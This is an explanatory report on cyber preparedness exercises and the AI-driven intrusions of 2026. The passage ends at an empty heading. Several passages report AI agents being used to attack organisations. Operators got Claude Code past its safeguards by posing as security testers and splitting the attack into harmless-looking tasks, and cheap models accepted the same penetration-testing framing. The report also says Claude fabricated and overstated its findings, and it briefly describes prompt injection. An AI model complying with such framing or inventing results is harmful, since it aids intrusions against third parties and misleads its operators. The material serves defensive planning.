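# Preparedness exercises for organisations facing AI-driven cyber intrusions

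## What the exercises are and what they test

In a cybersecurity exercise, an organisation rehearses its response to a computer intrusion. Staff work through a fictional or staged attack, in a meeting room or at their usual desks, then review what went well and what has to change. Banks, hospitals, manufacturers and public agencies hold these exercises because a serious intrusion requires quick decisions from people who mostly do other work the rest of the year.

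Since the summer of 2026, organisations running these exercises have had a new kind of attack to prepare for. In an AI-driven intrusion, AI agents choose and carry out most of the steps, while people set the goal and supervise to some degree. The response to an ordinary intrusion, carried out by people, provides a baseline for comparison.

### An ordinary incident, from alert to recovery

Suppose an employee of a pump manufacturer types a password into a fake login page on a Monday night. By Tuesday morning, a stranger is using the account to copy files from a sales server. Monitoring software sends an alert to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches for alerts and starts the response. The SOC may be part of the company or run by a contractor.

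An analyst in the SOC first checks whether the alert is real and how urgent it is. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends a preliminary review like this for every new report. It also recommends ranking incidents by risk instead of handling them in order of arrival. The analyst here sees a real account, a theft in progress and an important server, so the company declares an incident and an incident lead takes charge. The lead assigns and tracks tasks and usually maintains the record of what everyone did, which may later serve as evidence.

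Investigation and containment now happen at the same time. Incident handlers, who do the hands-on technical work, look for other places where the intruder has used the account. Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search can let the intrusion continue elsewhere unnoticed. Containment means stopping the spread, for instance by revoking the password or disconnecting the server from the network. The system owner, the manager responsible for the sales server, knows what else will stop working if it goes offline. If the warehouse takes its orders from the server, for example, the decision to disconnect it may go up to the executives, who often reserve the authority to shut down a critical service.

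Sometimes the handlers would prefer to watch the intruder for a while before intervening. That can yield evidence, but it also gives the intruder time to reach other systems, and Nelson and colleagues want the legal department in the discussion before anyone tries it. The lawyers also establish whether the company must notify customers or regulators, and they read the contracts with suppliers. Communications staff prepare a statement, since journalists may hear of the theft from someone outside the company. Many firms keep outside responders on contract to provide extra skilled staff. The contract should already specify what they may do on the company's behalf, such as switching off a service without asking first.

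Once the handlers have contained the intrusion, they eradicate it by deleting malicious software, disabling the accounts the intruder used and closing the intruder's way in. To recover, technical staff then restore systems from clean backups or rebuild them, change passwords and confirm that everything works normally. Afterwards, the organisation holds an after-action review, a structured discussion of what happened, why, and what to change, and uses the lessons to revise the plan.

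NIST's 2012 guidance described incident response as a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Nelson and colleagues replaced the cycle because it suited a time when incidents were fairly rare and teams usually finished within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months. Three of the six functions in their model (Govern, Identify and Protect) cover the standing work of managing risk. The other three (Detect, Respond and Recover) cover the incident itself, and lessons feed back at any point instead of only at the end. Because recovery can take so long, an exercise scenario that stops at containment leaves out what may be the longest part of the response.

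### Tabletop, functional and live exercises

In a tabletop exercise, staff sit together and say what they would do as a fictional incident unfolds. A facilitator presents the scenario, asks questions and keeps the talk on the objectives. For example:

The facilitator tells a pump maker's finance director, IT manager and lawyer that a customer has found the company's price list for sale online. They have twenty minutes to agree whom they would call and what they would switch off.

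In a functional exercise, staff perform their real tasks, with real tools and messages, against a simulated incident:

At ten past nine, an alert written by the exercise team appears in the SOC's queue. The analyst on duty must investigate it, open a ticket and get a decision from the system owner, while the actual server keeps running normally.

A live exercise has a real attack in it. An attacking team or program breaks into systems, either on a test network or in production, meaning the systems on which the organisation runs its daily business:

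Hired attackers have one week to reach the payroll database, starting from an ordinary employee's laptop. The security operations centre (SOC) does not know the dates and has to detect and stop the attackers.

The attackers in an exercise are the red team and the defenders are the blue team. Either may consist of people, software or both. To keep the attack away from production systems, organisers can use a cyber range, an isolated copy or model of a network built for attack and defence practice. If the blue team makes a serious mistake on a range, it can start again.

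Organisers move a scenario forward with injects, pieces of news or evidence that they give participants at planned moments. *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006) gives a dated example, in which participants learn that the vehicle carrying the backup tapes is stuck in traffic and will arrive three hours late. The organisers decide each inject's time, recipient, supposed sender, channel and exact text beforehand. A master list sets out all the planned events in order, with the response the organisers expect to each.

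A functional exercise needs a fair number of people who are not being tested. Controllers send the injects and keep the schedule. Simulators play absent parties, such as the police or a supplier's help desk. Data collectors record what the participants do, using criteria the designers set in advance. A tabletop exercise can run with just a facilitator and one data collector. After either kind, the participants hold an immediate debrief, called a hotwash, and the organisers write an after-action report with recommendations.

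Scenarios tend to be too long. Grance and colleagues advise keeping them short, because participants given a long, detailed story often spend more time picking it apart than working on the objectives.

### Where the practice comes from

Cyber exercises come from military war games, which gave them red and blue teams, and from civil-emergency planning. After Hurricane Katrina, the US Congress passed a law in 2006 that requires the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to run a national exercise programme. The *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020) is FEMA's doctrine for designing and evaluating exercises. It covers floods and epidemics as well as intrusions, and divides exercises into two types. Discussion-based exercises include seminars, workshops, tabletops and games, while operations-based exercises include drills (which practise a single operation), functional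 exercises and full-scale exercises. FEMA recommends a progressive programme, in which each exercise builds on the one before.

SP 800-84, the 2006 guide by Grance and colleagues, applied this kind of planning to computer systems within a single organisation. It still matters because SP 800-61 Revision 3, by Nelson and colleagues, gives little detail on exercises and refers readers to the older guide. The standard US instructions for running a cyber exercise are thus twenty years old, though much in them has lasted well, including the roles, the injects and the debrief.

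The sample emergencies are less useful now. They include a power failure, a fire and a hurricane, which a fixed list of events can represent because they don't adapt to evade the response. An intruder who loses one account tries another, and a scripted exercise can reproduce this only if its controllers prepare alternatives or improvise. FEMA's doctrine allows for this by letting the organisers of a game decide the consequences of players' choices during play, and by letting planners of operations-based exercises hold spare injects in reserve.

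The terms are also less settled than the manuals make them seem. Grance and colleagues define an exercise as a simulation held outside the working environment, so a live attack on production systems would not count as one. They reserve the word "test" for checks on equipment, such as cutting the power to a component. FEMA's full-scale exercise involves real movements of people and equipment, often across several agencies, but does not require an attacker. Anyone reading another organisation's after-action report should therefore check whether a "full-scale" cyber exercise included a real attack.

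### Training people, testing a plan and satisfying an auditor

An exercise can train the people in it, test the plan they follow, or satisfy an auditor. Organisations often expect a single afternoon's exercise to do all three, although these aims conflict.

An exercise meant for training should leave participants more capable. The scenario can be familiar, and repetition helps. Grance and colleagues use "training" more narrowly, to mean teaching staff their roles and the related skills. They want most of that teaching done before an exercise begins, though they count hands-on practice among the objectives of a functional exercise. Under FEMA's doctrine, organisers should remind tabletop participants that they are making decisions in a no-fault environment, which suits people who are still learning.

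An exercise meant to test a plan succeeds when it finds faults in the plan. For example, the person named as incident lead may have left the organisation, or the deputy may be unable to log in to the backup system as the plan assumes. Experienced staff may get through the whole scenario without opening the plan, which shows their skill but leaves the plan untested. A data collector who writes only "incident handled" will miss this. If everything goes smoothly, the plan may be good, or the scenario may have been too easy to reveal its faults.

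Auditors and funders need evidence that the exercise took place and that somebody recorded the findings. Grance and colleagues list compliance as an additional objective for some exercises, and cite the rule that US federal agencies must exercise or test their contingency plans and incident response at least once a year. FEMA requires its exercise paperwork as a condition of certain grants. In a June 2026 notice (Federal Register, 2026), the agency estimated that 253 state, local and tribal governments would submit 471 responses and spend 14,458 hours a year on them, or about 31 hours per response. In the private sector, security assessments of US defence contractors include an item on testing incident response, *IR.L2-3.6.3*, which uses a tabletop exercise as its example.

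Mandatory exercises are still worthwhile, since many organisations would probably hold none without the obligation. But an easy scenario can meet a yearly requirement as well as a hard one, and a manager who fears an embarrassing report has a reason to choose the easy one. Annual after-action reports are therefore weak evidence of readiness until someone has checked how demanding the scenarios were. It is best for whoever commissions an exercise to name its main purpose before anyone writes the scenario, because the purpose determines how hard the scenario should be and what the data collectors should look for.

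### What AI changes on each side

An attacker now needs fewer people and less time. The best-known tool of 2026 is ARTEX, an open-source framework that connects a language model to hacking tools so that it can run the stages of an intrusion. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that people with minimal expertise can use it against several targets at once, and that some intrusions have gone from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. At the pump maker, the incident lead might need three hours just to find the owner of the sales server. Defenders have also automated their work, so they now depend on tools that can fail during an incident. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a notice of 5 December that uses "SI" to mean AI, advises organisations to let software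 revoke credentials and isolate machines automatically and have staff review the action afterwards. The notice also warns of prompt injection, in which attackers hide text in an email, an invoice or a customer ticket, and an internal AI tool that reads it may treat the text as instructions. A tool may also be unavailable because the supplier's service is down, or it may produce a fluent but wrong summary of the evidence.

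People who design, run or pay for these exercises need to know whether they improve the response to a real intrusion, and which designs expose or miss the failures that a fast, automated attacker or a broken AI tool would cause. The FBI sees a similar gap in traditional penetration testing, in which hired specialists look for ways into a system, because these tests happen only periodically and measure resilience against attacks at human pace. A tabletop exercise in which the facilitator allows half an hour of discussion for every decision can also fail to show whether an organisation could respond to a faster attack.

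## Setting the speed and scale of the simulated attack

Anyone writing an exercise has to decide how fast the simulated attacker moves, how many systems it attacks at once, and how much of this the defenders can see. Planners who guess tend to make the attack too easy or too hard. Fitting it to the length of the meeting gives the defenders all the time they need, while a planner who has mostly read headlines may write an attacker that nobody could stop.

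Recorded intrusions are a better starting point. For each case, the planner needs to know how long it took, which two events that time was measured between, what traces defenders could have noticed, and which steps failed. The failed steps are easy to forget because published cases are mostly successes, and a scenario built only from successes makes every defence look useless.

### ARTEX and the attacks of autumn 2026

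ARTEX is the best-documented case. Its developer released it in July 2026 for authorised security testing, and attackers were using it by August, according to the FBI's alert of 13 November. The user types a goal in ordinary language, and a group of specialised agents turns it into commands and runs them. ARTEX has no language model of its own. Attackers mostly connected it to cheap Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's Flash family, which did not visibly resist when the attackers presented the work as penetration testing. The developer withdrew the code on 8 October, but copies and a paid version still circulate, and by early November researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control consoles exposed on the internet.

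The most useful number for a planner comes from the FBI, which reports that attackers in some intrusions gained privileged access, meaning an administrator's rights, in under three hours. Microsoft had published the same figure in October, after investigating a Chinese government-aligned group it calls Storm-0940. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) quotes the company as adding that most of the group's targeting failed. The FBI cites a single source for both the three-hour figure and the ConnectWise case described below, so it and Microsoft are probably reporting the same observation. *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that Canadian officials have also handled incidents in which attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in its cloud systems in less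 than three hours. Planners should therefore treat three hours as a documented speed for the quicker successful attacks rather than as an average.

These attacks are also noisy. ARTEX sends large volumes of conspicuous traffic, which may well set off alerts, but the FBI warns that the speed of such attacks leaves little time for a coordinated response. An organisation can therefore fail to stop an attack even when its monitoring detects it.

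A scenario can copy how the agents behave once inside a network. They read more than 110,000 entries in a directory of accounts and machines. They also listed the Windows computers that lacked the security sensor CrowdStrike Falcon, which told them which machines were unmonitored. Endpoint protection (security software on the individual machines) blocked them when they tried to move on to the domain controllers, the servers that check everyone's logins. A fair scenario lets such controls work where the organisation has them, and starts the attacker on a machine that lacks them.

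Attackers often get in through a system that gets little attention, such as a supplier portal, an old service or an app for sales staff. At the pump manufacturer from the earlier example, this might be a dealer portal that the IT manager has forgotten about.

Two campaigns give a sense of scale. In South Korea, criminals used ARTEX against financial institutions and took personal information on about 67,000 people. In the other campaign, attackers misused the credentials that the cloud backup service of ConnectWise, an IT management software company, uses to log in to customers' systems. The FBI writes that this enabled access to more than 2,250 tenants, a tenant being one customer's separate area in a cloud service. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Links ConnectWise Cloud Backup Compromise to AI-Assisted Attacks* (2026), Microsoft reported only that the attackers attempted sign-ins at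 more than 2,250 tenants. Microsoft's narrower finding is the safer basis for an exercise, in which thousands of customers would have a suspicious login to investigate and an unknown share of them would have an intruder inside their systems.

ARTEX is one of several frameworks. On 30 November, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also named Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026). By then, the agency had responded to numerous incidents at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure operators, though it has declined to say how many federal agencies were breached. CISA assesses that the frameworks increase the speed of attacks, the number of organisations attacked and the variety of routes attackers try, but do not change attackers' techniques or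 the vulnerabilities they target.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reached a similar view. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, and that none of the weaknesses involved were new. As recently as 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that nobody had observed a rise in attacks comparable to the summer's surge in software patches. The NCSC says the frameworks search exhaustively, learn immediately from failures and cost little to run. They can now find in minutes a forgotten key that might have gone unnoticed for years.

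A scenario writer therefore doesn't need to invent an exotic flaw. An unpatched portal and an old password are enough, and participants can't dismiss them as far-fetched. There is at least one apparent exception. Amazon has reported that hackers using Cairn may have found a previously unknown vulnerability while breaking into universities in Asia.

The FBI's notice of 5 December describes ARTEX as one example of a broader shift and lists signs that an AI agent is at work. The agent makes decisions quickly, rewrites failed requests within moments and uses credentials as soon as it finds them. In ARTEX attacks, new account names may appear within seconds. Some attackers also label their traffic with reassuring words such as "authorized" or "security-scan". These labels make a good inject because an analyst with a full queue may close the alert as a routine test.

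### What people still do in these attacks

Simulating the attacker as a machine that never pauses or makes mistakes would overstate what investigators have seen. People choose the targets and set the objectives, and in the case described in most detail they also approved the important steps.

That case dates from September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, a programming tool built on the company's Claude models, against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and they split the attack into small technical tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. At the peak it made several requests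 per second.

The human operators did a small share of the work, but they picked the targets, approved the move from scouting to breaking in, authorised the use of stolen credentials and decided what data to take. In Anthropic's example of finding and exploiting a vulnerability, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In its example of copying a database, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. Across both examples, the operator worked for at most half an hour and Claude for three to ten hours, which is how one person can run several intrusions at once.

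Claude also fabricated results and often overstated its findings. It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as a critical discovery, so the operators had to check every result. Anthropic regarded this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. This evidence comes from one company's study of its own product and is more than a year old, and newer models have been released since. A planner should therefore let false results slow the simulated attacker but not rely on them to protect the defenders. The exercise could also include bursts of logins with passwords that never existed, which are a plausible trace of such an agent, and an extortion note in which the attacker claims to have more data than it does.

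By autumn 2026, attackers needed less of the group's skill. The FBI finds that ARTEX requires little human interaction once someone has set the objective. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) quotes Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, describing sustained operations with "minimal human intervention". In one such operation, attackers stole credentials for AI services and used them to pay for the search for more, so running costs would hardly limit an attacker like that.

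People may take over later in an AI-driven attack. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the NCSC found some attacks gave intruders a foothold for further activity by agents or people. In an exercise, one controller can play the human operator. The simulated agents pause for a few minutes whenever they need the operator's approval, then continue at full speed. They change direction when the operator notices that the defenders have responded.

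### How far the strongest models get on a test network

Attackers using ARTEX have mostly relied on cheap models. The best evidence of what stronger models can do comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, the institute reported that two OpenAI models had compromised its most difficult range in every completed run without human help. The range, Zero Energy, imitates the office network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike earlier ranges, it has no weak route that the designers left on purpose.

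GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Median time and cost were 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its ranges before.

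These times do not transfer directly to a company's network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the main reasons. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team watching or responding, so the test did not show whether the models could have avoided detection. A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended, though no login credentials, so they started roughly where an attacker with a foothold would. The network was smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users. The institute had also switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use.

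The lack of defenders is the biggest gap for someone planning an exercise, because an exercise is mostly about the defenders. The nearest evidence comes from an older, weaker generation of model. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) notes that Claude Mythos Preview, which the institute tested in the spring, struggled against a hardened network with active defence. Its successors could do better.

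The best models needed 15 hours at the median and criminals with cheap ones have needed less than three, but the two figures measure different things. The criminals' time is for some of their successes, against whichever organisations happened to have a weakness, and it ends at privileged access. On the range, the models had to complete the whole task against a single hardened network. A planner can infer that good basic security probably slows attackers, though nobody has measured by how much.

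### Working out the time budget

The time budget is the time an attacker needs to reach the objective, minus the time defenders need to detect, decide and act. If the result is negative, the attacker reaches the objective before defenders have acted.

The simulated attacker takes 180 minutes to gain privileged access, based on the three-hour figure. The defenders' times in the table are illustrative and don't come from a study, so each organisation should replace them with times from its own tickets and call records.

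| Step | Minutes by day | Clock by day | Minutes at night | Clock at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An alert reaches the SOC | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| An analyst checks and ranks it (triage) | 40 | 55 | 40 | 55 |
| The analyst escalates to the incident lead | 30 | 85 | 30 | 85 |
| The system owner or an executive approves containment | 45 | 130 | 120 | 205 |
| A technician isolates the system or revokes the account | 20 | 150 | 20 | 225 |
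| **Left of the attacker's 180 minutes** | | **30** | | **−45** |

By day the defenders finish with half an hour to spare, which one unreachable system owner can use up. At night the only change is that approval takes two hours, because somebody has to wake an executive and explain the situation. The defenders then finish 45 minutes late.

Better monitoring alone would not be enough at night. Even if the alert arrived at minute zero, the remaining steps would still take 210 minutes, and the defenders would be 30 minutes late. With the other steps unchanged, approval must take no more than 75 minutes for the defenders to match the attacker's time. This arithmetic underlies the FBI's advice to automate containment and CISA's advice to designate people who may carry out preapproved containment actions.

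The daytime result depends on an early alert. In published cases, the clock starts at "initial targeting", when the attacker may still be looking at the organisation from outside and there is little to notice. With the other daytime figures unchanged, the half-hour margin disappears unless the alert arrives by minute 45. Allowing 180 minutes is also generous, since the recorded attacks took less than three hours. If the attack took 120 minutes, the same daytime team would be half an hour late.

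Scale matters as well as speed, because agents can attack several systems at once. Suppose five alerts arrive together at minute 15, and the only analyst on duty takes 40 minutes to triage each one. If the real intrusion is first in the queue, the daytime team finishes at minute 150, before the attacker gains privileged access at minute 180. If it is second, the team finishes at minute 190, ten minutes too late. If it is last, triage ends at minute 215, when the attacker has had privileged access for 35 minutes and nobody has escalated the alert.

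Adding a second analyst would increase the number of alerts that get a response in time only from one to two out of five. Ranking the alerts before examining any of them closely could help more, which is why NIST's advice to handle incidents by risk rather than in order of arrival is so important here. An exercise can test whether the analyst does this under pressure.

The exercise should continue after the defenders' time limit has passed. An intruder with administrator rights can add new credentials, after which revoking the stolen password no longer removes the intruder. Defenders who arrive 45 minutes late therefore have a different and larger job, which they also need to practise.

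### Three attacks to rehearse

Most organisations should begin by rehearsing the fast, noisy kind of attack that investigators are seeing now, because it has the strongest evidence of the three profiles. The attack starts at a neglected system such as the dealer portal. A burst of failed requests triggers an alert within about 15 minutes, and the AI agents then log in with credentials they found moments before. Endpoint protection blocks some of their movement, so they settle on a machine without a sensor. Unless somebody has stopped them, they hold an administrator account at minute 180. The exercise is worth running twice, once with daytime staffing and once under night rules, in which the real executive's phone rings at three in the morning or the controllers impose the delay. A script run by the controllers can stand in for the attacker, and whether to use actual AI agents is a separate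 safety question.

In the second, many things happen at once. Five systems raise alerts together, and only one of them leads to the payroll database. Meanwhile, a supplier reports that attackers may have misused its access to customers' systems, as in the ConnectWise case, but can't yet say which customers are affected. Its help desk can't help because thousands of other customers are calling too. The outside responders may also be busy. According to Greig, incident response firms told Reuters at the end of November that they had seen 30 to 100 percent more breaches over the previous month than a year earlier. A company whose plan depends on those responders should find out in the exercise what it would do if they didn't call back until the next morning.

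The third profile is quieter and partly a forecast. Martin reports an NCSC warning that attacks may become less noisy if future frameworks prioritise stealth, and attackers already use some stealthy methods. The FBI sees them taking over service accounts and access tokens, which programs use to log in and whose activity blends into normal business. For this profile, the planner can drop the burst of traffic and give the attacker more time, for example the 15.4 hours (924 minutes) of the median range run. That figure is a placeholder, because the range had no active defenders and the attacker had a head start. With it, the daytime team from the table could receive its first alert as late as minute 789, about 13 hours in, and still contain the attack. At night the limit would be minute 714. The approval step that decided the fast attack hardly matters here, and the outcome depends mainly on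 whether anyone notices that a backup account has logged in from an unfamiliar place.

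## What exercises have been shown to improve

The night team in the time-budget example finished 45 minutes late because approval for containment took two hours. A rehearsal might well shorten that step, since the analyst would know whom to call and the executive would have handled such a request before. There is little evidence for this benefit, although many regulators and insurers more or less assume it.

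Participants mostly value exercises and feel better prepared afterwards, and organisers usually come away with a list of faults in the plan. Few studies check whether the same people perform better next time. An insurance broker and IBM have both found that organisations that run exercises do better in real incidents, but those organisations probably differ in many other ways. The strongest studies come from maternity wards, where drills that seemed to prevent injuries in one hospital had no clear effect across Scotland.

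### Satisfaction and confidence

There is little research on cyber tabletop exercises. *Game-based learning* (Angafor, Yevseyeva and He, 2020) reviewed them as a way to train incident responders, who were in short supply. A later review, *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (Vykopal and colleagues, 2024), found that published work dealt mainly with exercises that followed a fixed sequence of events and did not systematically collect data on what trainees learned.

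The same research group has since run 25 exercises with 743 trainees. In *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education*, Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues (2026) report that engagement and collaboration improved, and that instructors could see more clearly how teams worked through a scenario. Their evidence is questionnaires that trainees filled in afterwards and focus groups with eight instructors. They had no comparison group, and most of the trainees were undergraduates, who aren't responsible for shutting down an organisation's servers or alerting its chief executive.

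Working managers have given similar answers. Kävrestad and colleagues held six ransomware exercises for 90 decision-makers from various sectors, according to Vykopal and colleagues. The exercises lasted 20 to 70 minutes, and participants found them valuable but too short.

Questionnaires of this kind tend to produce high scores. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* reports that more than 85 percent of participants in the Cook Islands and Mongolia agreed, after a pandemic tabletop exercise, that they were better prepared for a future health emergency. They gave these answers before any emergency had tested their preparedness.

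An organiser can still learn from such answers whether people found the scenario believable and would come back next year. But the answers are poor evidence of readiness, because even an easy exercise can raise confidence.

### Knowledge and performance in a later exercise

A knowledge test is better evidence than a satisfaction score, as long as the scores have room to rise. In *AgentBnB*, Anwar and Liu (2025) tested a browser version of an incident-response card game, in which AI agents play the other members of the team, with four graduate students. The students were keener to use it than the physical cards. However, the knowledge quiz was too easy to show much improvement, and even a harder quiz would have proved little with only four participants.

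In 2019, So and colleagues used a better design for a virtual tabletop exercise on emergencies involving children. They surveyed participants before and after the exercise and again one and six months later, and independent evaluators recorded what they observed. Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 15 studies in *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* and found that only this study and one other reported their methods adequately on every point. Cyber researchers could easily copy the design. By asking participants a few questions after six months, they would at least learn whether the owner of the sales server still remembers who may approve a shutdown.

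Performance in a later simulated attack is stronger evidence still, but a large randomised trial found that phishing training improved it only slightly. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health over eight months. Most employees who fell for a message immediately received one of several forms of training, while a control group received none. On average, the trained groups' failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. Recently completing the yearly security awareness course made no significant difference.

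The choice of bait affected click rates far more than the training did. About 2 percent of recipients clicked on a fake request to update an Outlook password, while about 31 percent clicked on a fake notice about a change to the holiday policy. Comparing this year's exercise with last year's raises the same problem, because a small change in the scenario's difficulty can hide a real change in the team's ability or be mistaken for one.

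Incident exercises may do more good than phishing training. They last for hours, a facilitator keeps people's attention, and participants practise a joint task, whereas a phishing lesson interrupts someone who wants to get back to work. Still, the San Diego training was of a standard kind that many employers buy, and without a control group nobody would have known how little it achieved. No comparable trial of cyber tabletop exercises seems to exist.

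### Insurance claims

Insurers and brokers are well placed to study real incidents, since they know which customers made a claim and have asked many of them about their security. Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reported the best-known result, that organisations that regularly hold tabletop exercises and breach drills are 13 percent less likely to have a material cyber event than those that do not. The company ranked response planning fifth among security measures, behind hardening (enforcing secure settings on every system), endpoint detection, logging and monitoring, and awareness training with phishing tests. The analysts matched questionnaires from thousands of organisations with claims data, according to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025).

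This result is slightly odd, because an exercise rehearses the response to a break-in and has no obvious way to prevent one. Marsh McLennan seems to have shared this view at first. Its 2023 study, *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, considered only measures with a large effect on how often attacks succeed, and left out response planning.

Practised teams may stop some intrusions before the damage is worth a claim. Marsh McLennan also suggests that exercises could help indirectly by leading an organisation to invest in other defences, although it might get the same benefit more cheaply by buying those defences directly. Or the exercises may contribute nothing, and the organisations that hold them may simply be careful about everything else.

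The method used in 2023 can't separate these explanations because the analysts assessed each measure without adjusting for the organisation's other defences. For each yes-or-no question, they divided the probability of a claim or reported incident among organisations that answered no by the probability among those that answered yes. A ratio above one means that organisations with the measure were less likely to have a claim or reported incident. Hardening scored 5.58, while a 13 percent lower risk would score about 1.15 (1 ÷ 0.87).

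Some of the 2023 ratios associate a security measure with more claims, not fewer. Multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password, scored 0.85 when organisations required it for all administrator accounts. Taken literally, this means that organisations with the rule were about 18 percent more likely to have a claim, but Marsh McLennan sensibly interpreted it as no discernible effect. The apparent benefit of exercises is no larger than this apparent harm, so it could easily have come from the same sort of distortion. The 2025 analysis uses newer data and may have improved on the method, though the announcement gives no margin of error for the 13 percent.

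The ranking puts awareness training and phishing tests above response planning, but the randomised San Diego trial found that this sort of training hardly helped. The two findings could both be right, since the trial covered one health system and some training is better than the kind it tested. But the ranking is based on correlations, and it may overrate exercises as it may have overrated training.

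*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) reviews 18 studies that link security measures to real outcomes. Eleven come from industry, and none is a randomised trial. In one of the industry studies, 69 percent of ransomware victims with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81 percent of those without it. Multi-factor authentication has no obvious bearing on whether an organisation can restore its files, so Woods and Seymour suspect that organisations that use it have better security in general. The same could be true of organisations that run exercises.

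The 13 percent figure could be too low for a good exercise. Woods and Seymour conclude that how an organisation implements a measure seems to matter more than whether it has the measure. A questionnaire that counts both an undemanding afternoon's discussion and a week of live attack as "exercises" would average the effects of useless and useful exercises. Insurers could distinguish them by also asking when the last exercise took place outside working hours and what the organisation changed as a result.

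### The cost of a breach

IBM's yearly survey compares how much organisations lost in a breach, an outcome that exercises are more likely to affect. The main sample in IBM (2023) covered 553 breaches. Organisations with a high level of incident response planning and testing had an average cost of $3.62 million, against $5.11 million for those with little or none. The difference of $1.49 million would cover the cost of many exercises, but exercises may not have caused it.

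Two other practices showed almost the same difference. Breach costs were $1.50 million lower with a high level of employee training and $1.68 million lower with a high level of DevSecOps, which means building security into software development. If each practice caused its own saving, an organisation that adopted all three would save $4.67 million, more than the $4.45 million cost of an average breach. More likely, the same well-run organisations tend to be in the lower-cost group for each practice.

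A company that pays for regular testing probably also has analysts on duty at night, working backups and outside responders on contract. It may be in a different industry, or hold data that is cheaper to lose. Another problem is that IBM's researchers interview people after the breach. In the 2023 survey, half of the organisations that increased their security spending after a breach put money into response planning and testing. Some interviewees may therefore have described what their organisation does now instead of what it did before the breach.

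IBM acknowledges these limits in its *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, which is based on 600 organisations. It warns that the sampling was not scientific, that the sample probably leans towards organisations with mature security programmes, and that omitted variables might explain an unknown part of the results. Interviewees estimated the costs themselves. The report lists 30 factors that raise or lower the cost of a breach, but response planning and testing is not among them. The nearest item, offensive security testing, was associated with a cost $184,109 below average. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 2023 one, which compares high with low levels of testing. The report still recommends testing response plans regularly, which may be right, but the survey supports that advice only weakly.

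### WannaCry and a plan untested locally

A well-documented incident can show how a lack of rehearsal causes trouble, which averages can't. On 12 May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware spread worldwide and hit England's National Health Service. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending, described the response in *Investigation: WannaCry cyber attack and the NHS* (2017). The attack disrupted at least 81 of the 236 hospital and other trusts in England, and NHS England estimated that it led to more than 19,000 cancelled appointments.

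The health department had a plan that set out who should do what in a cyberattack, but had not tested it at local level. When the attack came, it was not immediately clear who should lead the response, and local organisations reported the problem to various bodies, including the police. Some had lost their email to the attack or had shut it down as a precaution, so staff used mobile phones and WhatsApp instead.

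Even a simple local tabletop would probably have exposed these faults. A facilitator only has to ask whom the hospital would call first, then tell participants that its email is down. But rehearsal would not have fixed the main cause, which was unpatched or unsupported Windows systems. The auditors found such systems in all the infected organisations, and found that relatively simple steps could have protected them. The auditors also had no group of well-rehearsed trusts to compare with the others, so their account can't show how many appointments an exercise would have saved.

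WannaCry also forced local staff to respond at the speed of software, nine years before ARTEX, because it spread without a person choosing each target. It did not adapt to what defenders did, whereas an AI agent can. A researcher halted much of the spread the day it began by activating a switch in WannaCry's code, but planners can't count on an AI-driven intrusion having such a switch.

### Health emergencies and maternity drills

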